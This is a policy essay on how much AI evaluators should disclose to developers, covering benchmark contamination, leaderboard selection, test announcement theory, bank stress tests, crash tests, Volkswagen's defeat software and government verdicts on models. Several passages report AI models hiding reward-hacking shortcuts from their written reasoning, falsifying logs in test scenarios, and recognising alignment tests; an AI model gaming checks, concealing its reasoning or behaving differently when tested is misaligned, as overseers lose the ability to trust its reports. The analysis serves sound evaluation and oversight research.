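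The amount of fitting also varies. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) examined cases where automated tuning picks settings that seem better but do worse on new data than settings it had already tried. It found no such loss in about 60% of tuning runs and some loss in the rest.

Companies gain more from reusing a test when they can try many versions privately and publish the best. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) studied Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks models by asking people which of two replies they prefer. In simulations, companies that submitted more private versions gained a systematic advantage. The researchers then entered two variants of one model, Aya-Vision-32B, in the real ranking, and nine other models ended up between them.

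That gap reflects both a real difference in quality and luck, so it overstates what selection alone can do. The researchers therefore also entered two identical copies of a smaller model, whose scores could differ only by luck. A government evaluator needs to know how many versions the developer tried, because a pass by the only candidate is stronger evidence than a pass by the best of 20, even if the developer never saw a test item.

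The largest distortions have come from tests whose items developers could see. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems, each based on a real bug already fixed in public code. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) explained why the company had stopped reporting scores on it. OpenAI had used another model to question three leading models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about the problems. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem text for at least some of the problems.

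The strongest evidence came from flaws in the test. OpenAI audited 138 problems that one of its models often failed and judged 59.4% of them to be flawed. Some required a particular name in the code that the instructions never mentioned. GPT-5.2 nevertheless solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. On one of them, the model's written reasoning included the unmentioned name and the software release in which it first appeared, which suggests that the model may have already seen the answer.

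The leak here came from public code that companies had collected for training, not from an evaluator. But an evaluator should expect the same effect after sharing the items themselves (level 5). It can also happen by accident, if a developer stores the evaluator's examples and later includes them in training data.

OpenAI recommended a replacement, SWE-Bench Pro, on which leading models' scores rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then withdrew the recommendation because the company estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. If that estimate is right, at least 10 of the 80 points came from broken tasks. Some of the broken tasks had tests so weak that an incomplete repair would pass. A rising score can therefore reflect better programming, prior exposure to the answers or flaws in the marking, and evaluators can't tell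 from the total alone how much each contributed.

A developer's access to test items can weaken a result even if nobody shows that the developer misused them. Epoch AI, a research organisation, built the mathematics test FrontierMath with funding from OpenAI, which had access to most of the problems and solutions. Few outsiders knew this when OpenAI announced a record score in December 2024. Epoch AI said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the material, and it held out some problems to check later results. Those problems gave outsiders a way to test OpenAI's assurance.

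### Why alignment tests need separate treatment

Held-out items usually expose fitting in capability and safeguard tests, but they can fail to do so in alignment tests, because a model that recognises tests may behave well on every item, including the held-out ones, and behave differently in real use. The bound gives no protection either, because it assumes the test items are a fair sample of the situations that matter.

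Suppose an evaluator reports that a model falsified a safety log, and includes the full conversations and the model's written reasoning. The developer trains the model on those examples until it stops. The model may have learned to keep honest logs, to recognise this kind of scenario, or to falsify logs without mentioning it in its reasoning. Rerunning the examples could give equally good results in all three cases.

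Google has measured how training can hide a behaviour. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), gives figures from a small training run that was not part of any released model. The model sometimes took shortcuts that earned a good mark without doing the task properly, and the training process accidentally penalised it for discussing these shortcuts in its written reasoning.

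Over the run, features of the answers that usually indicate such a shortcut became 26% more common, while terms related to these shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning. Someone who read only the reasoning might have concluded that the problem was going away. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of shortcuts rose in proportion to the features that indicate them, the number of unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled.

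In a comparable run without that penalty on its reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning them, but it was one small run, and no outside evaluator took part.

Avoiding penalties on a model's written reasoning may not be enough to keep that reasoning accurate. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* describes training in which models learned to cheat on programming tasks. The researchers added a common penalty that keeps a model close to its original behaviour and is not aimed at its reasoning in particular. With that penalty, the model cheated while its reasoning described an honest attempt at the task.

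The evidence on models that notice tests comes mainly from OpenAI's o3. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, tracked o3 through a part of its training meant only to improve its abilities. During that period, the share of alignment test cases in which its reasoning mentioned that it was probably in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%. The training contained no alignment scenarios, so o3 developed this habit without feedback from any alignment test. Earlier work found that such reasoning affected how often o3 misbehaved.

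Later training, which did include safety and alignment, had mixed effects. In a scenario that tempts the model to falsify a log, misbehaviour fell from 95.2% of cases to 0.7%, and reasoning about graders and monitors fell from 54.9% to 2.7%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya could not yet tell whether o3 had learned to behave well for the right reasons or had stopped writing down its reasoning about the test. In another scenario, where the model has to admit that a programming task is impossible, reasoning about graders and monitors barely fell, from 62.1% to 58.3%.

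They also warn about a cycle similar to how a developer might use detailed alignment findings. Developers catch a model misbehaving, turn the case into a test, and then change the model until it does well. Each round may favour models that are better at working out what the overseers can see. An evaluator could reduce this risk by sharing examples on the condition that the developer uses them to investigate the cause and keeps them out of training. The evaluator would need access to the developer's training records to check compliance.

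## When announcing a test helps and when it invites gaming

A developer can also prepare for a test before receiving any feedback if the evaluator announces what the test will cover. The announcement can range from a list of risk areas to the test items themselves. Economists have worked out when announcing does more good than secrecy for exams, policing and banks. Car safety provides real results to compare with their theory.

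### Lazear's speeding drivers

Schools face the same choice when they decide how much to tell students about an exam. *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test* (Lazear, 2006) examines the question using the example of drivers and police.

Suppose the police can watch only a few miles of a long road. If they keep the locations secret, every mile carries the same small risk of a fine, so drivers slow down everywhere if they think the risk outweighs the time saved, and speed everywhere if they don't. If the police announce the locations, nearly everyone slows down there and speeds on the rest of the road. The same reasoning applies to exams, with topics in place of miles and learning in place of slowing down. Lazear concludes that it is better to tell students who find learning hard exactly what the test requires, and to give more able students a vaguer standard.

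The same reasoning applies to a hypothetical AI test in which the evaluator has time to test two of ten risk areas. Each tested area that a model fails delays its release, which costs the developer $10 million. Securing an area costs one developer $1 million and another, with weaker staff, $4 million.

If the evaluator keeps its choice secret, each area has a 20% chance of being tested, so neglecting one costs $2 million on average. The first developer therefore secures all ten areas, while the second secures none because securing an area would cost it more than $2 million. If the evaluator names the two areas in advance, both developers secure those two and neglect the other eight.

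| Cost of securing one area | Areas secured if the choice is secret | If the evaluator names the two areas | If it names four and tests two of them |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $1 million | 10 | 2 | 4 |
| $4 million | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| $12 million | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose the evaluator tests t of n areas, a failure costs the developer L, and securing an area costs c. Keeping the tested areas secret works best when c is less than (t/n) × L. Naming them works better when c is between (t/n) × L and L. If c is greater than L, the developer would rather fail than secure the area.

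The last column of the table shows a compromise. Each of the four named areas has a 50% chance of being tested, so neglecting one costs $5 million on average, and even the second developer does the work. If five areas were named, the average cost of neglect would fall to $4 million, the same as the cost of the work, so the second developer would gain nothing by doing it. *A Rational Theory of Random Crackdowns* (Eeckhout, Persico and Todd, 2005) uses similar reasoning to explain why police sometimes concentrate on a few places or periods. Spreading officers evenly could leave the risk of being caught too low to change anyone's behaviour.

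An evaluator that tests many developers has to choose one approach for all of them. If each developer's cost is either $1 million or $4 million, naming the two areas secures more than secrecy only when over 80% of developers have the higher cost. For the list of four, the threshold is 60%.

The penalty for failure matters as much as the cost of securing an area. If the penalty were only $3 million, neglecting an area under a secret test would cost $0.6 million on average, and even the first developer would do nothing. This is a concern for AISI and CAISI, whose tests are voluntary. A developer may still fear bad publicity or care about the risk itself, but otherwise a secret government test gives it little reason to prepare. More testing has the opposite effect. If the evaluator had time to test five areas and the penalty were the original $10 million, secrecy would lead both developers to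 secure all ten.

Lazear's model leaves out an important problem with announcing test items, which is that a developer who knows them may only fit its model to the test without making it safer. Drivers who know which mile of road is watched do slow down there, so announcing the location produces a real, if limited, safety benefit.

### Why secrecy can make banks too careful

*Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* (Leitner and Williams, 2023) studies a regulator that uses a model, here a set of equations, to predict how much a bank would lose in a crisis. Banks game the model if the regulator reveals it, but if the regulator keeps it secret, they may avoid investments that would be good for society because they fear failing the test.

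A hypothetical bank could earn $5 million by lending to small businesses, but it thinks there is a 30% chance that the regulator's model will rate those loans as too risky and the bank will fail the test. Failing would cost $20 million, so the expected loss is $6 million, which is more than the loans would earn. The bank buys government bonds instead, and the small businesses go without loans that the regulator might have welcomed.

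Publishing the model would remove the bank's uncertainty, but the bank might also discover that the model underestimates losses on hotel mortgages and move its money into them. The regulator could instead keep the model secret and make the test easier. If the chance of failing fell to 20%, the expected loss would be $4 million and the bank would lend. However, some banks with too little capital would also pass.

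Leitner and Williams show that some disclosure may be best even when the regulator can adjust the test's difficulty, for example if banks have a high appetite for risk or if capital shortfalls are not very costly. If disclosure can only rise or only fall along a scale, the regulator does best to reveal its model on one side of a cutoff and not on the other. Without that restriction, the best amount of disclosure rises to a single peak and then falls.

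For AI, the closest equivalent to the missing loans is a harmless request that the model refuses. A developer that fears a secret safeguard test could make its filters so strict that chemists and security researchers can't get ordinary help. An evaluator can announce that it will also count wrong refusals, which can reduce this problem without revealing any attacks.

The two theories differ on heavier penalties. In Lazear's model, they make secrecy work better, because people take even a small chance of detection seriously. In the bank example, doubling the cost of failing to $40 million would raise the expected loss at a 20% risk to $8 million, and the bank would again stop lending. So a secret test with severe consequences may produce much effort, some of it wasteful or harmful. The condition about shortfalls matters for AI too, because if the failure a test is meant to prevent would be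 catastrophic, gaming does more damage and the case for revealing the test is weaker.

### The Federal Reserve reveals its models

US bank regulators have largely settled this argument in favour of disclosure. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, runs an annual stress test of large banks. It devises a hypothetical severe recession and uses 21 models to estimate each bank's revenue, losses and remaining capital over nine quarters. Capital is the bank's own money, which absorbs losses before depositors or other lenders do. Since 2020 the result has helped to set each bank's stress capital buffer, the extra capital it must hold, so a worse result can leave less money for dividends.

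Until 2018 the Fed gave only a broad description of its stress-test models. According to Duke University's *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* (2020), new rules in 2019 added information on certain equations and key variables, and illustrations of how the models treat hypothetical loan portfolios. Banks wanted more detail. According to SIFMA's *Fed Proposal Marks Progress in Improving Stress Test Transparency*, the Bank Policy Institute, the American Bankers Association, the US Chamber of Commerce and others sued the Fed in December 2024. The Fed announced the same month that it would propose changes.

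The Federal Reserve's *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025), released on 24 October, proposes that the Fed publish full documentation of its models every year, including their equations, variables, coefficients and known limitations. The Fed would also ask for public comment on each year's scenario and on major changes to the models, and would answer substantive comments before making those changes. The equivalent for an AI evaluator would be to publish its grading rules and testing software, then ask developers to comment on next year's attacks.

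The Fed would still have some freedom over the scenario. For example, the proposal gives only a range for the gap between mortgage rates and government bond yields. The gap would peak 0.7 to 1.6 percentage points above its starting level, and the peak would be at least 3 points. A bank could prepare for that range but could not calculate the exact figure in advance.

#### The case for disclosure

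The Fed expects banks to plan better when they understand how a new line of business would affect their capital requirements, and it expects outsiders to find mistakes in the models. Kupiec goes further in *A regulatory stress test to-do list*, arguing that no one can independently verify the accuracy of confidential models. Kupiec uses data from the 2008 crisis to show how inaccurate models could lead banks to put resources in the wrong places.

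Fairness matters too, because the stress test affects how much money a bank can pay out. Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, complained of large year-to-year swings and the lack of any meaningful appeal, according to the ABA Banking Journal (2025). The Financial Services Forum's *Fed Proposal Marks Progress in Improving Stress Test Transparency* quotes a joint comment from February 2026 in which the banks' associations welcomed the disclosure as legally required and asked for further changes to align capital charges with risk.

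#### The case against it

Michael Barr, a Fed governor and Bowman's predecessor, has opposed the plan throughout. In his speech *Preserving the Dynamism and Credibility of Stress Testing*, Barr (2025) compared full disclosure to handing out test questions in advance. His best evidence is from the late 2010s, when some banks bought short-term financial contracts that would pay out in a deep recession like the one in the test. Investors thought such a recession very unlikely, so the contracts were cheap, but they reduced some banks' projected losses by billions of dollars. In a real downturn, the contracts would have been far too expensive to renew.

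Supervisors eventually dealt with the practice, but banks had done it without the full models, knowing only roughly what kind of recession to expect. The episode supports Barr's fear of gaming and suggests that keeping the full models secret was not enough to prevent it.

When the Fed issued its proposals, Barr (2025), in *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability*, set out ten objections. Several of them apply to AI evaluators:

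- Banks will complain about the parts of a model that overstate their risks and keep quiet about the parts that understate them. If the Fed responds to those complaints, the test gradually becomes easier.
- Models will go out of date because every major change needs a public consultation.
- Banks will invest less in their own risk management and rely on the Fed's models. They may then all buy the same favoured assets and share the same blind spots.
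- Nobody can make the models secret again if disclosure turns out badly, at least until the Fed has changed them substantially.

Barr also calculated that the new models for credit, market and operational risk would have raised projected capital ratios by about one percentage point, or roughly $115 billion, had the Fed used them in 2024 or 2025. The Fed expected a change to its revenue model to offset much of this increase. Barr's figure measures the effect of choosing more lenient models, not of publishing them. According to Barr, the Fed accepted that publishing the models would increase gaming but did not estimate by how much.

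#### From the proposals to the final rules

In February, the Fed confirmed its 2026 scenarios with few changes. It also kept banks' existing buffers until 2027 while it considered public comments on the new models, as Bloomberg Government's *Fed Unveils Stress Test Criteria as Agency Overhauls Exams* (2026) reports. Barr (2026), in *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension*, saw this as the stagnation predicted in the earlier dissent, because the consultation had left banks with requirements based on old information.

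*Banks ace stress test, but no capital changes at stake* (Campbell, 2026) reports that large banks' total capital fell in the June test by the smallest amount since the 2020 reform. We can learn little about disclosure from this result, because Barr had already described the proposed scenario as one of the milder ones and the result did not change any bank's buffer.

The Fed's board approved the final rules by six votes to one on 30 September 2026, with Barr against. The rules closely follow the proposals. 鲍 reports in *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*, a Chinese news article on the vote, that the Fed will average each bank's results over two years, starting in 2028. The Fed expects the changes to halve the yearly swings in capital requirements without materially changing their overall level. Banks with large trading businesses will face two different market shocks each year, and the one that causes the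 larger loss will count. This should make gaming harder, because a bank that protects itself against only one shock gains nothing if the other is worse.

There is no evidence yet on whether banks will game the published models. That evidence will probably take years to appear, and it may take a real recession to show whether banks had enough capital.

Barr has proposed instead that the Fed stop using the stress test to set capital requirements. The Fed would set the buffers by a general rule and keep the test as a flexible way to look for weaknesses, so banks would have a much weaker claim to see the Fed's models. Christopher Appel, a former Fed official now at the campaign group Better Markets, also wants the Fed to use the test to find problems and press banks to correct them. AISI's tests already resemble this approach because they carry no formal penalty. A government that made them a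 condition of release should expect developers to demand the test items and grading rules, much as the banks did.

### What published crash tests changed

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers, publishes exactly how it crash-tests cars. In 2012 it introduced the driver-side small-overlap test, in which a quarter of the car's width, on the driver's side, hits a rigid barrier at 40 miles per hour. Of the first 11 cars it tested this way, all luxury or near-luxury models, only three earned one of the top two ratings, "good" and "acceptable".

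In response, 13 manufacturers had changed the structure of 97 models by 2016, and nearly three-quarters of those models then earned a good rating. To find out whether passengers had benefited too, IIHS took seven small SUVs with good driver-side ratings and ran the same crash on the passenger's side, which it had never rated.

Only one of the seven, the Hyundai Tucson, performed well enough for a good rating. Three were acceptable, two were marginal and one, the Toyota RAV4, was poor. The barrier pushed up to 13 inches further into the RAV4's passenger side than into its driver's side. A buyer who saw only the published ratings would have thought all seven protected people equally well in this kind of crash.

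This is close to what Lazear's model predicts. Manufacturers concentrated on the announced side, and some neglected the other. That wasn't necessarily a bad result. The driver's side was a sensible place to start because every car on the road has a driver and many have no front passenger. IIHS had even encouraged manufacturers to fix the driver's side first if this meant improving more cars sooner.

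IIHS then made the passenger-side crash a published test too. In the first group of ratings, in 2017, 10 of 13 midsize cars earned a good rating. Comparing these cars with the SUVs is rough because they are different kinds of vehicle, but announcing the second test probably helped. The pattern appeared again in 2022, when IIHS added a back-seat dummy to an older frontal test that car makers had long since mastered, and only two of 15 small SUVs earned a good rating.

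Published crash tests have also made people safer in real crashes. IIHS found that drivers of cars rated good in its older frontal test were 46% less likely to die in a frontal crash than drivers of cars rated poor. In its side test, the same comparison showed a 70% lower risk of death when another vehicle struck the driver's side. Some of these differences may arise because careful drivers choose safer cars. That is unlikely to explain the whole gap in side crashes, because the side-crash study adjusted for the driver's age and sex and the vehicle's type and weight.

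### Volkswagen and the test its cars recognised

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) also published its emissions test, but with a much worse result. In the test, a car runs on rollers in a laboratory and follows a fixed pattern of speeds. Volkswagen installed software that detected the test from the position of the steering wheel, the speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure. The software turned the pollution controls fully on during the test and reduced them on the road. There, the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides, which damage people's lungs.

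Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the problem by measuring emissions on ordinary roads. In a 2014 study for the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation, they found that one Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the US limit and another 5 to 20 times, although both had met the standard in the laboratory.

Volkswagen blamed technical faults and recalled about 500,000 cars for a software update. California's air regulator retested the updated cars and found that emissions had fallen only somewhat. The regulator kept varying its tests until Volkswagen's explanations no longer fit the results. If it had repeated only the published test, the updated cars would have passed, as they had before the update.

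Volkswagen admitted the deception, which affected about 482,000 cars in the United States with model years going back to 2009, in September 2015. A week after making the case public, the EPA wrote to all manufacturers that it would add tests using any driving pattern and conditions a car might reasonably meet in normal use. It kept the published test and did not tell manufacturers what the extra tests would be.

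The extra tests produced results in less than six weeks. The EPA accused Volkswagen of using similar software in larger diesel engines, which emitted up to nine times the limit. Their software began relaxing the pollution controls about 23 minutes into the drive, one second after the opening phases of the standard test would have ended. In January 2017 the agency accused Fiat Chrysler of using undisclosed software in about 104,000 diesel vehicles, and in 2022 the company's US arm pleaded guilty to criminal conspiracy.

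The penalties help explain why a few secret tests can have a wide effect. US law allowed a fine of up to $37,500 per car, so a manufacturer that expected even a 2% chance of being caught would face an average fine of $750 per car, more than the few hundred dollars it would save by cheating. But Volkswagen cheated for years under the same law, so the maximum fine evidently wasn't enough to deter cheating while manufacturers could expect the EPA to run only the published test. By announcing that it also ran secret tests, the EPA gave manufacturers a reason to expect detection without telling them how to avoid it.

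### How far the comparison with AI holds

Car makers and AI developers both have limited engineering time, and both are likely to spend more of it on what evaluators measure. AISI found that one model had strong safeguards for biology and weak ones elsewhere, a gap that resembles the difference between the two sides of the RAV4. This doesn't prove that announced tests caused the gap, because developers had their own reasons to worry about biology.

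A good result on an AI test often shows less than a good result in a crash test. A crash test closely reproduces the harm it measures. A real car hits a barrier, and instruments in the dummy record forces that would injure a person. The easiest way to pass is usually to build a stronger car. Many AI tests are proxies for a harm that nobody can safely produce. A set of questions about laboratory work can show what a model knows, but a person who wanted to cause an outbreak would also need materials, practical skill and time. A developer could also train a model to do badly on questions in that format while leaving it just as helpful to someone with a failing experiment.

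Safeguard tests resemble crash tests more than most capability tests do, because a jailbreak that works for the evaluator would usually work for an attacker too. But a developer can block wording it has seen, so evaluators can more safely announce a risk area, such as biology, than the specific requests or attacks. If the developer doesn't know those, the easiest way to improve its result is more likely to improve the safeguards too.

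Attackers can also read public announcements. This risk doesn't arise with the IIHS crash tests, but someone looking for help with a weapon could learn a lot from a list of what evaluators test. In the hypothetical case with ten risk areas, a public list of the two tested areas would also reveal the eight untested ones, which developers have probably neglected. An evaluator can partly avoid this problem by giving the list only to developers.

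Alignment tests are most like the Volkswagen case, but a language model can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it, as OpenAI's o3 did, whereas Volkswagen's engineers had to write software to do this. Realistic tests are also harder to create for AI. The EPA could have someone drive the car on a road, but an AI evaluator has to invent a situation that the model can't distinguish from ordinary use, which gets harder as models improve.

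IIHS can compare its ratings with thousands of deaths in real crashes. AI evaluators can't yet confirm that better test results mean fewer disasters, because the most serious harms are rare or have not happened. But they could copy the study of the seven SUVs by choosing several AI models that did well in an announced area and trying similar attacks in an area that no evaluator had announced.

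## What a pass/fail verdict can and cannot do

A pass/fail verdict is the least an evaluator can report, but it is enough for some decisions. The people making those decisions could do little with more detail, such as 500 harmful requests and a grading rubric. If a law requires developers to take extra precautions once a model reaches a certain level of ability, the developer and the government mainly need to know whether the model has reached it. An official deciding whether to allow a release ultimately needs a yes or no. So does a hospital that wants to know, before it buys a product, whether a competent body has checked it.

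A fixed limit also commits the evaluator to a standard in advance. If the limit for every company is that its model may answer no more than 5% of the requests, the evaluator can't quietly pass a favoured company whose model answered 7%. But this works only if somebody outside the evaluator can see the limit and the score. AISI avoids the problem by not certifying models. Governments that do use verdicts for AI differ widely in how much of their reasoning they show developers.

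### Errors near the limit

In the invented safeguard test, the model passes if it answers at most 25 of the 500 harmful requests. Because the measured rate varies by chance, a model slightly better than the limit can fail and a slightly worse one can pass. The table gives the chances if the evaluator draws the requests at random. The last column assumes that the developer submits the same model three times, with 500 new requests each time, and needs only one pass.

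| True rate | Chance of passing one test | Chance of passing at least one of three |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3% | over 99% | almost 100% |
| 4% | 89% | over 99% |
| 5% | 55% | 91% |
| 6% | 20% | 49% |
| 7% | 4% | 12% |
| 8% | under 1% | 2% |

A model with a true rate of 4% is within the limit but fails the test about one time in ten. A model with a true rate of 6% passes about one time in five, and has about an even chance of passing at least once in three tries. Real tests are probably somewhat less reliable, because requests that share a disguise tend to succeed or fail together, so 500 of them provide less information than 500 unrelated ones.

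Drawing new requests for each retest prevents the developer from fitting the model to the old ones, but after enough retests the model can still pass by luck. The developer may not realise this has happened. Its engineers make a small change after each failure and try again, and when the model passes they conclude that the last change worked.

The evaluator could set a stricter pass mark. If it allowed only 16 answers instead of 25, a model with a true rate of exactly 5% would pass less than 4% of the time. But a model with a true rate of 4%, which should pass, would then fail nearly four times in five. A larger test reduces both errors. With 5,000 requests and a limit of 250, a 4% model would fail less than one time in 500, and a 6% model would pass less than one time in 500. A test that large is practical when software can send the requests and mark the replies, but much less so when a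 chemist has to read each one.

Evaluators need a separate rule for repeated tests. If the model hasn't materially changed, the evaluator can combine the results and allow at most 75 answers in 1,500 requests. A model that answers 6% of requests would then pass less than 6% of the time instead of about half. The evaluator has to know what the developer changed between tests to apply this rule, so it should ask for a description of the repair before agreeing to a retest.

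The evaluator could also allow a third result. It might pass a model that answers 16 requests or fewer, fail one that answers 34 or more, and call anything in between too close to decide without further testing. This reveals little more about the test than a plain pass or fail, and it keeps officials from treating 25 and 26 answers as very different results.

### China's published limits

China tests generative AI services as part of registering them. In 2024 the Financial Times reported that a company had failed its test without getting a clear reason. A company that doesn't know why it failed has to guess what to fix.

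The criteria are now public. The Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025) took effect on 1 November 2025. It mainly covers services that could shape public opinion or mobilise people, and it requires at least 90% of a sample of the model's replies to be free of 31 listed kinds of risk. Baidu, Alibaba and DeepSeek were among the many organisations that helped draft the standard, so the largest developers should know the criteria well.

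The standard also covers refusals. According to a summary by Tech Jack Solutions, the assessor samples 300 questions that the model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95% of them. It may refuse at most 5% of a separate set of 300 legitimate questions, so a company can't pass by making its model refuse everything.

With only 300 questions, luck matters more than in the invented test. A model that wrongly refuses 6% of legitimate questions would pass that part about 28% of the time. Having several limits also makes a good model more likely to fail at least one of them. A model with a true error rate of 4% on both kinds of question is within both limits, but would still fail at least one part more than a quarter of the time.

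A company can learn from a published limit what to aim for, but not which of its replies failed. It can partly make up for this by testing itself. The standard suggests that providers build a bank of risky questions, use it to improve the model, and test again after each change. That is a sensible way to find faults, but a provider that drew its compliance test from the same bank would risk tuning the model to the test.

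### The classified US threshold

The US government has chosen the opposite approach for hacking ability, with a threshold that only some people may know. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. It directs several agencies to develop a classified benchmark and set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US codebreaking and electronic intelligence agency, makes the determination after consulting other officials. The agencies share these assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". The order sets no minimum for what developers must be told and gives them no right they could enforce in court.

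On paper, the verdict has modest consequences. A developer may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The order rules out using these provisions to create a compulsory licence. If a designation leads only to a month of voluntary review, an error near the threshold does little harm and the developer hardly needs a full explanation.

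Timing matters more, because a company that learns late that its model counts as covered may have to postpone a launch it has already announced. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* reports that companies wanted to know early whether models still in development were likely to qualify.

The framework the administration completed in August was supposed to settle such details, but the public knows it only through leaks. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that officials went through it on 4 August with a larger group that included Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft. According to Axios' *Scoop*, the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either condition. Officials from several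 parts of the administration take part in each review, and they encouraged companies to submit near-final models.

Submitting a nearly finished model makes the verdict more relevant to what the public will use. It also leaves the developer less time to fix anything the government finds, so a "not yet" without an explanation is a bigger problem for the developer.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it, with no qualified outsider to catch mistakes. A wrong designation could come from a flawed benchmark, a badly chosen threshold or bad luck. A developer that learned only the result couldn't tell which had happened, and nobody else could check.

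### The order that took Fable 5 offline

An earlier case shows how much harm a verdict without reasons can do when it takes effect immediately. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released two versions of one model. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Claude Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to selected partners. The US government had tested Fable before its release, and an Anthropic source told Axios (2026) that the company had explicit approval to deploy it.

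Two days later, Amazon's chief executive told the US Treasury secretary about the jailbreak Amazon's researchers had found. At about 1 p.m. on 12 June, officials called Anthropic and told it to withdraw both models because of a "national security threat". Anthropic asked what the threat was so that it could fix it, but the officials gave no further details, according to the same source.

That afternoon, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring a government licence before any foreign national could use either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone. Lutnick did not explain in the letter why the restrictions were necessary, according to Bloomberg, which saw a copy (News Times, *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, 2026).

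Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, says officials had given the company only verbal evidence of one possible jailbreak, which consisted of asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws. Anthropic had also reviewed a report that it believed was the basis for the order, so it had to infer what it was accused of.

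Once Anthropic had the evidence, it could test the accusation. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models found the same software vulnerabilities as Fable 5. Amazon had also recorded one case in which Fable 5 wrote code to exploit a vulnerability. All eight other models Anthropic tried could do the same, including its own small model, Haiku 4.5. In a letter with more than 40 signatories, cybersecurity experts made a similar argument about other leading models.

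Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, defended the order before a House committee in July, saying it rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks and not on a phone call (S&P Global, 2026). He named CAISI as the body that makes such assessments. Anthropic has an interest in making the jailbreak look trivial, and its tests don't rule out that officials knew of something worse. Outsiders can't settle the disagreement without seeing the government's evaluation.

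The repair took detailed discussion. Anthropic sent engineers to Washington, where they argued that they had already solved the problem. CAISI and the NSA told them the changes weren't good enough, a US official said in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026). Tom Brown, one of Anthropic's founders, worked with government specialists on how the models behave under stress. The resulting updated classifier also interrupted more harmless programming work. The government lifted the last controls on 30 June, and both models were available again the next day.

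The order achieved its immediate aim within hours because nobody could misuse the model while it was offline, but it did not help with the repair. Officials might reasonably stop a model first and explain later if they think attackers are about to use a jailbreak. But the evidence here came from Amazon, so officials could have handed it over that afternoon without revealing any government test items or thresholds.

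The approval before release had a similar weakness. A record of the attacks the government had tried and the results it had accepted would have shown whether Amazon's method was new or one the testers had already judged tolerable. With only a "yes" from early June and a "no" from 12 June, the developer could not tell whether the evidence or the standard had changed.

#### Other models

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 went through a milder version of the same process. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that Lutnick wanted every relevant part of the government to have tested and approved the model. Axios' source explained that it had "Mythos-like" capability. OpenAI first released the model to a small group of partners on 26 June, at the government's request, and got permission for a full release on 8 July.

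The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these cases have left the system voluntary in name only. Kessler's testimony partly supports this. When asked how the government could make the next company cooperate, he replied that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" to limit models whose developers don't follow the order's route. A developer would be unwise to treat designation as a formality, whatever the order's text provides.

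The practice may also extend beyond these two cases. In August, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that the NSA wants access to "all" AI models, but the agency's deputy director didn't say which companies were taking part. On 6 December, *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reported that the administration had "rejected or pulled back several models", and compared the arrangement to a secret regulatory regime.

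VandeHei names none of these models and gives no reasons for the decisions. The developers may have received full explanations in private, and if so, they could fix what the NSA objected to. But no one else can use the verdicts even to tell which models passed. A bank can't take a rejection into account if it never learns of it, and it can't compare the rejected model with one that passed.

### What the European Commission must disclose

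The European Union has set out what a company can see before it pays a fine. Under *Article 92* of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission's AI Office may evaluate a general-purpose model when the company's own information isn't enough to establish whether it complies with the law, or to investigate risks that could affect the EU as a whole.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since 10 August, sets out the procedure. The European Commission can demand access to a model's source code and its weights, the numbers produced by training that determine how the model behaves. It can also make the company switch off any logging that would record the evaluators' work, a protection AISI has to negotiate for.

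If the Commission is considering a fine, it proceeds roughly as follows:

1. It sends the company its preliminary findings.
2. On request, it gives the company every document mentioned in those findings, with business secrets and other confidential information blacked out.
3. It generally lets a few outside lawyers and technical experts, whom the company hires and names in advance, read a fuller file without those deletions. They may not pass the contents on to the company.
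4. It gives the company at least 21 days to reply in writing and submit evidence.

The Commission withholds its internal documents and correspondence, although it may disclose whatever it needs to prove an infringement. These rules would give it a reason to choose its evidence carefully. In the invented test, if the Commission's preliminary findings cited a file of all 500 requests, the company could ask for that file. The Commission would probably prefer to cite a description of each weakness and a few example conversations, and argue that the remaining requests were internal.

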